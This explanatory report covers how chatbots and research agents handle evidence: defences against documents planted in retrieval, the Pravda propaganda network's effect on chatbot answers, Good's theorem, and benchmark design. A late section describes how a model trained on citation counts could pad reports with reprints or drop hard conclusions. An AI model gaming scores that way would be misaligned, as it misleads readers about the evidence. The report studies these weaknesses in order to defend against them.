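| Method | Questions: no attack | Top result planted | Tenth result planted | Biographies: no attack | Top result planted | Tenth result planted |
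|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance when there was no attack, and its advantage over RobustRAG was greatest for biographies, where RobustRAG loses a lot of information by reducing each answer to keywords. In a test with 50 documents, a version of ReliabilityRAG that works on random samples still performed reasonably well when the attacker controlled 40% of the documents. That test used only relevant documents and placed the planted ones at the bottom of the ranking.

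The guarantee is easiest to see if the contradiction detector makes no mistakes and honest documents never contradict each other. With ten documents and four planted, the six honest ones form a consistent group. Any consistent group containing a planted document must exclude all the honest ones, so it has at most four members and is smaller than the honest group. The guarantee therefore holds if fewer than half of the documents are planted.

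Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result for an imperfect detector. If at most a fifth of the documents are planted and the detector's error rates are low enough, the chance that a planted document survives shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows. But more documents also require a more accurate detector. With ten documents, two of them planted, the detector must report a false contradiction between honest answers less than about 6% of the time. With 50 documents, ten of them planted, the limit is about 1.25%. The detector they used mislabels about 9% of ordinary test pairs and 30% of deliberately difficult ones. Not all of those mistakes are false contradictions, but the proof may not cover the system as built.

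The preference for higher-ranked documents is based on the assumption that attackers can't easily place text near the top of search results. But they can do so by commenting on a popular Reddit thread, since the comment appears on a page that already ranks highly.

The method also works only if the planted claim contradicts other documents. Genuine pages that recommend other restaurants in Austin may not contradict one that recommends an invented restaurant, and the invented chemistry feature may not appear on any genuine page. In such cases the planted document could join the largest group. RobustRAG's keyword count would probably remove both claims, because each appears in only one passage. It would also remove a real restaurant or a new scientific result that only one page reported.

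## The Pravda network: propaganda sites in chatbot answers

Experiments with planted documents do not show how often real propaganda reaches AI answers. The best-studied real case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda. In March 2025, NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. A study published that October in Harvard's Misinformation Review put the rate at 5%. The two groups of researchers asked different questions and scored the answers differently, which probably explains much of the gap.

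### Millions of articles and very few readers

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries in dozens of languages. The network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French government agency, exposed it in 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and do no reporting of their own.

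The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published about 20,000 articles every two days, or 3.6 million a year. Few people read them. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The nonprofit therefore suspected that the articles were aimed at AI systems, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

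The low traffic may have another explanation. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, the Harvard journal's study (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and a high article count would help them do that.

Contractors for other governments have also tried flooding. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes an Israeli-funded website that posed as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days.

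### Training data or live search

The network's propaganda can reach a chatbot's answer through the model's training data or through a web search. Filtering search results can block these pages but cannot remove what the model learned from them in training.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found some of the network's articles in Common Crawl, a source of raw training data, along with signs that models had absorbed them. State media articles also remain in training collections after filtering. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million of them from FineWeb, a set of collections whose makers had already filtered them for quality and removed duplicates. Many of those articles are presumably accurate, since state media also report sports results and the weather.

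The network's share of all training text must be tiny. If its articles average 500 tokens, a year's output would be 1.8 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the 15 trillion in the English part of FineWeb alone. Its articles could still make up most of the text about an obscure claim. But finding them in a training collection does not show that they changed any chatbot's answers.

The evidence for live search is much stronger. Seven of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's audit cited specific articles from the network. One answer cited an article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March. No company could have trained and released a model on that article in that time, so the chatbot must have found it by searching. Viginum also reports that the network uses search engine optimisation to raise its pages in search results.

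### Three audits in 2025

NewsGuard asked chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, in three ways each. The "innocent" question was neutral, the "leading" one was phrased as if the claim were true, and the "malign" one was meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern. They repeated each question four times per chatbot in each city because answers vary.

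*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a test in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, each in five languages. ISD looked only at sources.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | ISD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 (tested in April) | October 2025 |
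| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 300 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% | Not measured |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12.4% | 8.2% | Two links in total |
| Cited any Russian state-attributed source | Not reported | Not reported | 18% |

The two audits' results differ much more on false claims than on links to the network. NewsGuard found links about one and a half times as often as Alyukov and colleagues did, but false claims more than six times as often.

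Scoring explains some of the difference. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, which makes its rate hard to check.

### How the questions change the rate

NewsGuard asked the ten chatbots, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Six repeated the claim as fact, although Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* Zelensky had banned it, a question that is easier to answer with "no". They also asked several weeks later, when more corrections may have been online. In November 2025, UTS (2025) published an informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot both called the story false and linked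 to fact-checks.

ISD varied the wording of its questions. On peace talks, it asked about the main obstacles to peace (neutral), asked why Ukraine was refusing to end the war (biased), and asked for details of how Ukraine and NATO were prolonging the war for profit (malicious). Alyukov and colleagues varied how obscure the claim was. The table gives the share of answers that cited a Russian state-attributed source (ISD) or the Pravda network (Alyukov and colleagues).

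| Audit | Type of question | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| ISD | Neutral | 11% |
| ISD | Biased | 18% |
| ISD | Malicious | 24% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Well-known claims that major media had debunked | 0% (0 of 96) |
| Alyukov and colleagues | NewsGuard's claims | 9% (14 of 160) |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | 12.5% (20 of 160) |

One well-known claim was that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and an obscure one was that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. An auditor who tested only one type of claim could have reported a rate of zero or of one in eight for the same chatbots on the same day. These rates don't show how often ordinary users see such links, because nobody outside the companies knows how often people ask such questions.

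### Citing a site, repeating its claim and rebutting it

A chatbot can cite a propaganda site while rejecting its claim, or repeat the claim without citing the site. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited the Pravda network. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited the network, but Copilot, Grok and ChatGPT together gave only the other seven false answers.

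Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. About two thirds of the other 30 either warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. The remaining third presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", which makes it seem more credible than it is.

In NewsGuard's test, too, about 151 of 450 answers (33.6%) repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to the network's false stories. At least 95 of the false answers, or 63%, therefore had no such link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which accounts for some of these. A chatbot could also have found the claim at an outlet the network copied, or accepted the premise of a leading question. The 33.6% therefore measures how often chatbots repeated claims that the network had also published, not how often the network was their source.

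Later headline figures also combine different failures. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a test with more than 3,100 questions in which answers about elections failed "on accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. Only 36% of those answers contained a factual error. In the same test, 35% of answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled media, but citing such media may be appropriate when a user wants to know a government's position.

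Refusals can also count as failures. NewsGuard (2025) reported a fail rate of 40% for June 2025, made up of 28.5% false answers and 11.5% that neither repeated nor refuted the claim. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that Chinese chatbots failed on 53% of pro-China claims and Western ones on 24%, a gap due mainly to the Chinese chatbots often declining to answer. A designer who tried to minimise this fail rate would discourage refusals caused by censorship, which withhold evidence from the user, but also refusals made because no reliable evidence exists, which are correct.

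### Chatbots and search engines in 2026

For a newer test, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the results for six chatbots and four search engines.

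The chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers (7%). The search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages (15%), meaning that all the relevant links on those pages gave only false information. The standards differ, since a page with one accurate link and nine false ones would have passed.

AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links below them, although most of the 62 summaries debunked the story. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. The poor result therefore reflects particular products more than summaries in general. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many answers marked as failures still gave useful context.

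The 7% failure rate is far below NewsGuard's 33.6%, even though the monastery question assumed the false story was true. The difference does not measure improvement, however, because the claims, the chatbots and the definition of failure all changed. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that researchers had found chatbots still citing sources that European law restricts.

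### Data voids

A data void is a question that few reliable pages address, so a single page, or one publisher's copies, can dominate the search results. Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain their results better than grooming does, because the chatbots cited the network only for obscure claims.

Obscure subjects are more vulnerable because fewer good pages compete with the network's copies. Suppose the network publishes twenty copies of a story and a search tool picks ten pages at random from those on the subject. If 200 good pages exist, the ten will include about one copy on average. If only one good page exists, at least nine of the ten will be copies, and there is a 52% chance that all ten will be. Real search engines rank pages instead of drawing them at random, but ranking can't help if no good page exists.

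An agent that counts agreeing pages would be most confident in the second case, where nearly all of the pages are copies. Even if it counted the copies as one source, it would have a single unreliable report and little or nothing to weigh against it.

The "data void" and "grooming" explanations are largely compatible. An invented event starts as a data void because no honest reporter has written about it. Lawfare describes how the Russian operation Storm-1516 spreads its stories through so many fringe outlets that they appear in search results. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could create voids deliberately, but they doubt that the Pravda network does so, because it copies stories whether or not Western media have covered them. That is a fair argument about the operators' intentions, but it makes little difference to an agent, since indiscriminate copying also fills the voids.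 Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, also considers the Harvard journal's findings compatible with NewsGuard's.

Corrections can also fill a void. According to Abu-Fadel, Morgan Wack and colleagues found that models rejected 93% of the false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers tend to choose widely shared stories, which also get more ordinary coverage, so the fact-checks may not account for the whole difference.

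A lack of independent coverage is sometimes evidence against a claim. One of the obscure claims was that a Russian missile had killed NATO generals in the Ukrainian city of Sumy. Suppose that independent news outlets would report such an attack 95% of the time if it had happened, and would mention the story 10% of the time if it had not. Finding no independent report then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.05/0.90, or 1/18, lowering a 50% probability to about 5%. A lack of coverage would be much weaker evidence against a minor local event, which might go unreported even if it happened. The inference also requires a search tool that would have found the coverage if it existed.

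### Blocklists and reliability ratings

The Pravda network is a nearly ideal target for a blocklist, a list of sites the system may not use. It publishes nothing original, so blocking it loses almost no information. ISD recommends that chatbot companies block Russian state-attributed sources or label them clearly. For outlets that speak for a government, labeling suits a research agent better than blocking, because a report on Russia's stated war aims, for example, has to cite Russian officials.

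NewsGuard doubts that blocking the network would be enough, since the operators keep adding domains and the same stories remain available at their original sources. ISD found that ChatGPT, when asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. A blocklist containing only RT's own domains would have missed it.

Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026) had the same problem with the training data for their language model, which covers 34 European languages. They removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, about 5% of the total. This removes propaganda from sites not on the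 sanctions list, but it also removes honest Russian writing on the same subjects, including criticism of the war.

A more precise method is to classify each page by what it claims. *SWARM* (2026) provides data for testing this, with 2,183 search results in nine languages that people labelled by whether they supported a pro-Kremlin narrative. A classifier of this kind could detect a reposted article on an unknown site, but it could also misclassify an accurate but unpopular report as propaganda.

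Reliability ratings cover many more sites than sanctions lists, but they rely more on judgement. NewsGuard gives the Pravda network 7.5 points out of 100, which few people outside Russia would dispute. Its ratings of American political sites are much more controversial. Republican politicians have accused it of treating conservative outlets unfairly, and NewsGuard replies that it applies the same published criteria to every site and invites publishers to respond. NewsGuard also sells its data to AI companies, so it benefits when its audits make chatbots look unreliable.

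In 2023, Hause Lin and colleagues compared several sets of ratings from different raters and found that they matched closely. This makes it less likely that one firm's quirks determine the scores, but raters with similar backgrounds could still share a bias. The evidence against the Pravda network is different because Viginum documented who runs it and how it copies its articles. A designer can block a network on such evidence, use disputed ratings only to adjust how much weight a source gets, and show users which ratings the agent relied on.

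Source ratings don't cover a domain registered yesterday. An agent that rejects every unrated site will block new Pravda domains, but it will also block small local newspapers, which may be the only outlets that sent a reporter to cover a story. The agent could tell many of these sites apart by checking whether an article's text appeared earlier on another site, because the Pravda network copies its stories and local papers usually write their own.

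## Good use of evidence and how to test for it

Blocking a website discards any true reports it carries, which an ideal reasoner would never need to do. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before a decision never lowers the decision's expected value, provided the reasoner handles the evidence perfectly. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the same idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

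### Why free evidence cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

Suppose someone has to choose one of several options and can read a source first. For each thing e that the source might report, let P(e) be its probability and V(a, e) the expected value of option a to someone who knows e. A person who decides without reading must pick the same option whatever the source would have reported, so the best they can expect is

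max over a of [ Σ P(e) V(a, e) ]

A person who reads first can pick a different option for each e, and expects

Σ P(e) [ max over a of V(a, e) ]

Every term in the second sum is at least as large as the matching term in the first. Reading the source therefore never lowers the expected value, and raises it unless the same option is best whatever the source reports.

For example, a firm can launch a product that will earn $100,000 if a claim about its market is true and lose $250,000 if it is false. Launching makes sense only if the claim is more than 71.4% likely to be true. The firm starts at 50% and can read reports that are each right 65% of the time. One supporting report raises the probability to 65%, which is too low to justify launching, so a single report has no value. Two independent reports both support the claim 27% of the time. When they do, the probability rises to 77.5%, and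 launching has an expected gain of about $21,300. Averaged over all cases, having both reports is worth about $5,800.

### Where real agents fall short

Philosophers dispute how widely the theorem applies, even to ideal reasoners. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, show that it fails for people whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers, at least under the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. This matters for research agents, which can seldom say whether a website is right 55% or 85% of the time. Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, argues that some rational inquiries are biased in a way that makes free evidence not worth having. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions, including that gathering evidence does not change the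 facts that matter to the decision.

For research agents, the bigger problem is the theorem's more ordinary assumptions, that evidence is free and that the agent judges its sources correctly. Reading costs money, and the firm should pay no more than about $5,800 for its two reports. Agents also misjudge their sources. Suppose the firm's second report is a copy of the first, and its agent takes it for independent confirmation. The firm will then launch whenever the first report is favourable, which happens half the time. The expected loss from each such launch is $22,500, so the firm loses $11,250 on average by using the copy, even if the copy was free.

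A model with limited reasoning ability can also do worse after reading material it cannot handle, as the small forecasting models did when given news articles. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measured one such weakness by changing the order in which reports appeared but not when the events happened. This shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 percentage points and barely changed GPT-6 Sol's.

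*The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* (Sikorski and Gebharter, 2025) challenges the idea that one should always use all the available evidence. In the paradox, a fingerprint examiner who knows that the suspect confessed may reach the right conclusion more often, but the court also hears about the confession and so counts it twice. A lead agent that tells its helpers which answer it expects can double count its own hunch in the same way.

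Finally, an opponent may choose what the agent sees. Suppose a company commissions ten independent reports, each right 65% of the time, and publishes one that favours its product. Even if the product is bad, there is a 98.7% chance that at least one report will be favourable. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the product is good should move to only 50.3% if they know how the report was selected, but will move to 65% if they take it at face value. Good's theorem protects only the reader who accounts for the selection.

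### Seven habits

An agent that cannot meet Good's conditions can still limit the damage. It should:

- trace each important claim to the study, witness or document it came from;
- count those origins instead of pages;
- weight each source by its track record on the topic;
- search for evidence against its leading answer;
- stop when no affordable further reading is likely to change the answer;
- state how confident it is and who disagrees;
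- say so when the evidence is too thin for an answer.

Models may correctly state what these habits require and still not follow them. Zhang and colleagues gave 13 models invented scenarios where two sources disagreed. Trusted checks had confirmed seven of one source's last eight reports and four of the other's last eight. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which source had the better record and which claim the evidence supported. They then swapped the records and measured how much the answer to the second question changed. The table shows results for six of the models.

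| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice when the records were exchanged (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

The researchers did not define a correct choice, because the scenarios left the dispute open. But a source that is right half the time deserves no weight, so if nothing else separates the two reports, a model should always choose the one from the source with the better record. Only GPT-6 Sol did this. GPT-5.4 nearly ignored the records but responded strongly to whether reports had separate origins, so a model can use one kind of evidence well and another poorly.

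Instructions can help a model use evidence about its sources. Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts about each source just before the decision, which raised the effect of exchanging the records from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Arranging these facts in a ledger did not increase the effect further, but a rule for weighing them raised it to 64 points. A smaller Qwen model ignored the records under every version of the prompt. The rule also made the larger model respond less to when events had happened, so a designer who adds such a rule should recheck the model's other habits.

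Searching for contrary evidence matters partly because agents tend to keep their early impressions. Sharma and Suchdev cite a benchmark, DeepHalluBench, in which research agents favoured evidence they encountered early or repeatedly. An agent that searches only for supporting evidence will also find it for many false claims, as the ten commissioned reports show.

The stopping rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because the agent has to judge whether a realistic amount of further reading could change the answer. In the launch example, one report alone can never change the decision, so an agent that looked only one report ahead would not start reading. After one favourable report, a second independent one is worth up to $11,625. After one unfavourable report, it would take three favourable ones in a row to justify a launch, so the agent can usually stop.

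Stating confidence lets readers with different stakes use the same report. "The claim is 65% likely, on the word of one source" would stop the firm from launching, but it could be enough for someone who stands to lose as much as they might gain. "A source confirms the claim" wouldn't help either of them decide. Naming the dissenters and giving their reasons lets a reader who knows the field judge whether the agent weighed them properly.

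### Should an agent defer to authorities?

Most expert bodies have been right far more often than a typical web page, which is an argument for deferring to them. Critics reply that an agent that always defers will repeat their mistakes to everyone who asks.

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as fact on social media that Covid-19 was not airborne. In May, health officials in Washington State reported that 52 of the 60 other people at a choir rehearsal attended by one ill singer had confirmed or probable infections afterwards. In July, 239 scientists appealed to health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO then accepted that it was possible in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but did not plainly call the virus airborne until December 2021.

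Part of the mistake came from a rule that health agencies had taught for decades, that droplets larger than five micrometres soon fall to the ground. In 2021 a team that included a historian and several aerosol scientists traced the figure through old papers. They concluded that it came from confusion with the size of particle that can reach deep into the lungs, and that the early experiments on falling droplets supported a boundary nearer 100 micrometres. Dozens of official documents agreed on five, but their agreement was weak evidence because they had copied the figure from one another.

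Open-ended doubt can do more harm than deference to experts. Around 2000, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, took seriously a small group of scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS, and his government delayed treatment. Harvard researchers later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths. In another example, the WHO advised doctors in March 2021 to use ivermectin for Covid-19 only in clinical trials, but an agent that trusted its own reading of the meta-analyses at the time could have concluded that the drug prevented most deaths.

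A rough calculation helps show when an agent should overrule an authority. Suppose the authority is right on 95% of a given type of question, the agent's own reading is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the authority is right about 83% of the time. But if the agent finds that the official position rests on one old, misread figure, it might lower its estimate of the authority's reliability on this question to 70%. The authority would then be right in only about 37% of disagreements.

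An agent should therefore start from the authority's position and depart from it only for a specific reason it can show, such as a break in the chain of sources behind the claim or new evidence the authority has not considered. General suspicion of institutions is not enough. The agent should also report serious dissent even when it sides with the authority. In the spring of 2020, such an agent would have given the WHO's position, added that aerosol scientists disagreed and that the evidence was only weeks old, and noted that opening windows was an easy precaution in case they were right.

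### A test with paired evidence

Designers can test several of these habits by keeping a claim fixed and changing only the evidence that follows the first report. They give the agent one report that supports the claim, then one more item, which may be a copy of the first, a second report from the same study, an independent confirmation or an independent contradiction.

If each report is right 65% of the time and the claim starts at even odds, we can calculate the exact probability the claim should have after each addition. One report gives odds of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86 to 1. An independent second report multiplies the odds by 1.86 again, giving 3.45 to 1, or 77.5%. A copy of the first report leaves the odds at 1.86 to 1. For a second report from the same study, the table assumes that the two reports' errors have a correlation of 0.3, one of the cases for which Shao and colleagues computed exact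 weights. The last three columns show what three faulty agents would answer.

| Item added | Warranted probability | Agent that ignores additions | Agent that counts every page | Agent that counts each source once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Copy | 65% | 65% | 77.5% | 65% |
| Second report from the same study | 72% | 65% | 77.5% | 65% |
| Independent confirmation | 77.5% | 65% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
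| Independent contradiction | 50% | 65% | 50% | 50% |

Each claim should be tested with both a copy of the first report and an independent report, because a bad agent can pass either test alone. An agent that ignores everything after the first report passes the copy test, and one that counts pages passes the test with independent confirmation. The answer should be 12.5 points higher after the independent report than after the copy, but each of these bad agents would give the same answer after both.

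The designer should check the levels as well as the difference, since an agent that answered 40% and 52.5% would also get the difference right. The designer can then use the report from the same study to distinguish an agent that weighs partial dependence correctly from one that strictly counts each source once, the rule that made strong models less accurate.

The items in a pair should differ only in their origin. If every copy is verbatim and every independent report is worded differently, an agent can pass by comparing texts. Some copies should be paraphrases, and some independent reports should closely resemble the first. Using invented people and products stops a model from answering from memory. The designer should also vary which item comes first and use many claims instead of repeating one. If an agent's answers typically vary by 10 points from claim to claim, 50 pairs would measure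 the gap to within about 4 points.

In recent experiments that come close to this test, Zhang and colleagues compared two messengers who passed on the same observation with two who passed on separate observations. Separate observations moved GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. With the evidence arranged differently, though, independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one point. Testing with a single set-up can therefore give a misleading picture of how a model treats the origins of its evidence.

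Krishna and colleagues used real clinical trials, for which nobody can calculate an exact probability. Besides second papers on the same trial, they added contradictory trials and trials of the wrong patients. GPT-5.5 handled both correctly. For example, when the first evidence had found fewer falls among older people and an added trial of high-dose vitamin D found more, it noted the conflict. Its mistake with second papers was therefore not a general failure to read the evidence.

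Designers don't need exact probabilities for questions with known outcomes. Shao and colleagues show that designers can estimate how much an instruction helps from the difference in Brier score between an agent's answers with and without it. The full set of 14,400 requests in their study cost only $0.43 to $80.06 per model.

Most of these experiments give the model the relevant documents and often label their origins. A research agent has to find the documents and work out their origins itself, so a full test would place the paired pages in a fixed search collection and score the finished report. The test should also include false labels, because Kawada and Kellis found that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing verifies the claim. An agent that passes with accurate labels could still believe a copy falsely labeled as an independent investigation.

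### What current benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for research agents mostly grade finished reports. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search and research products in August 2025. Their program splits each answer into statements and builds two grids, one showing which sources each statement cites and one showing which sources support it. Five of the benchmark's eight measures use one or both grids. For the 168 debate questions, whose wording takes a side, the benchmark also checks whether the answer gives arguments for and against.

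| Research product | Sources listed per answer | Statements that no listed source supports | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity | 7.7 | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3 | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| Gemini | 33.2 | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| You.com | 57.2 | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| You.com ARI | 198.6 | 62.9% | 0.0% |

Products that listed more sources did not reliably support their statements better. The product that listed the most gave no one-sided answers, as one would hope from wide reading, but that is only one product, and most of its statements lacked support. A language model judged support, and its judgments correlated only moderately with people's (0.62 on 100 checks). The products have also changed since then.

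Two of the measures do not distinguish independent confirmation from copying. "Source necessity" is the smallest share of the listed sources that could support all the supported statements. A report that backs one claim with two independent trials scores 50%, the same as if the second were a reprint of the first. "Citation thoroughness" is the share of all possible correct citations that the report includes. If a report lists ten reprints of one story, it scores 10% for citing one of them and 100% for citing all ten. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also state that they do not check whether the answers are right.

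*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) tests 17 systems on 100 tasks that need current information. It scores presentation, consistency, coverage, depth of analysis, whether factual claims have citations, and whether the citations support them. In market analyses, GPT-5's reports averaged 43.8 unsupported claims, and Open Deep Research's averaged 68.4. None of the six measures rates how reliable a source is. For example, one coverage question asks whether the report gives the size of a market in 2024 and 2025, and a figure from a content farm satisfies it as well as one from a national statistics office.

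*DRACO* (2026), from Perplexity, comes closer. Experts wrote roughly 39 criteria for each of its 100 tasks. About half cover facts that a correct answer must contain, and 12% concern citing primary documents. Answers can lose points for errors, and dangerous medical advice carries the heaviest penalties. Perplexity's own agent came first with 70.5%, while the Claude model it runs on scored 59.8% with ordinary search tools. The tasks came from requests that had left Perplexity's users dissatisfied, and experts revised any task on which its agent scored above 90%, so the selection should have put the company at a disadvantage. An outside group should still repeat the test before anyone relies on the ranking.

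DeepResearch Bench, which many of the studies above use, has two sets of scores. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, one set covers comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. The other measures the number and accuracy of citations, according to *Autonomous Research Agents*.

| Benchmark | Checks whether facts are true | Rates the reliability of sources | Separates copies from independent confirmation |
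|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTRACE | No | No | No |
| LiveResearchBench | Only internal consistency and citation support | No | No |
| DRACO | Yes, against facts chosen by experts | Partly, by rewarding primary documents | No |
| DeepResearch Bench | Only citation support | No | No |

These benchmarks grade the report an agent wrote from the evidence it found. Even in DRACO, an agent that remembered the right facts from training could score as well as one that weighed its sources carefully. The paired test can distinguish these agents because it changes the evidence and measures whether the conclusion changes accordingly.

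### How counting citations can reward padding

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores many attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If a benchmark with faults is used for the scoring, the model learns whatever behaviour those faults reward.

Suppose the score counts citations that support their sentences. A report with 40 claims and one good citation for each has 40 supported citations. If the model adds four reprints of the source to every claim, the total rises to 200 and citation accuracy stays at 100%, but the reader learns nothing more. Removing duplicate links would not prevent this, because each reprint has its own address. The model could also raise the score by adding easily supported claims, such as the year a company was founded.

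Rewarding only accuracy creates the opposite incentive. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that checking individual claims misses whatever a report omits or words too vaguely to test. A model trained on such checks could raise its score by leaving out the hardest and most useful conclusions.

LiveResearchBench discourages one kind of padding by counting an error for every attached source that does not support the claim. It does not penalize reprints, because they do support the claim. A better reward would credit a second citation only if it leads to a separate origin, and would also reward accuracy on questions whose answers the developer knows. The developer would also need to keep some paired tests out of training to see whether the model had learned the habit or only the test's format.

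### What developers report

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that human testers had noticed its early research agents favoring content farms, a problem its automatic tests had missed. Its engineers added rules about source quality, but the company published no figures for how much the agents improved. The engineers also had a language model grade reports on five criteria, including whether the agent chose primary sources over weaker secondary ones. That criterion rewards a useful habit, but a grader that judges sources by appearance can mistake a paper from an invented institute for a primary source, as agents did in the experiments with planted documents.

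When OpenAI launched its research agent in February 2025, it warned that the agent could have trouble telling authoritative information from rumours and often failed to convey uncertainty. The system card that followed describes the product's safety tests and risks, such as instructions hidden in web pages, breaches of privacy and invented facts. It reports no test of how the agent weighs sources that disagree, although OpenAI had acknowledged that weakness at launch.

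By 2026 developers had made source quality somewhat more explicit. Perplexity's criteria in *DRACO* include a preference for primary documents, so an agent can gain or lose points for its choice of sources. A specialist can choose which websites OpenAI's agent uses or favours, drawing on knowledge of their track records that the agent lacks. A list of trusted sites doesn't show when two of them have printed the same news agency story, so the agent still has to trace where their claims came from.
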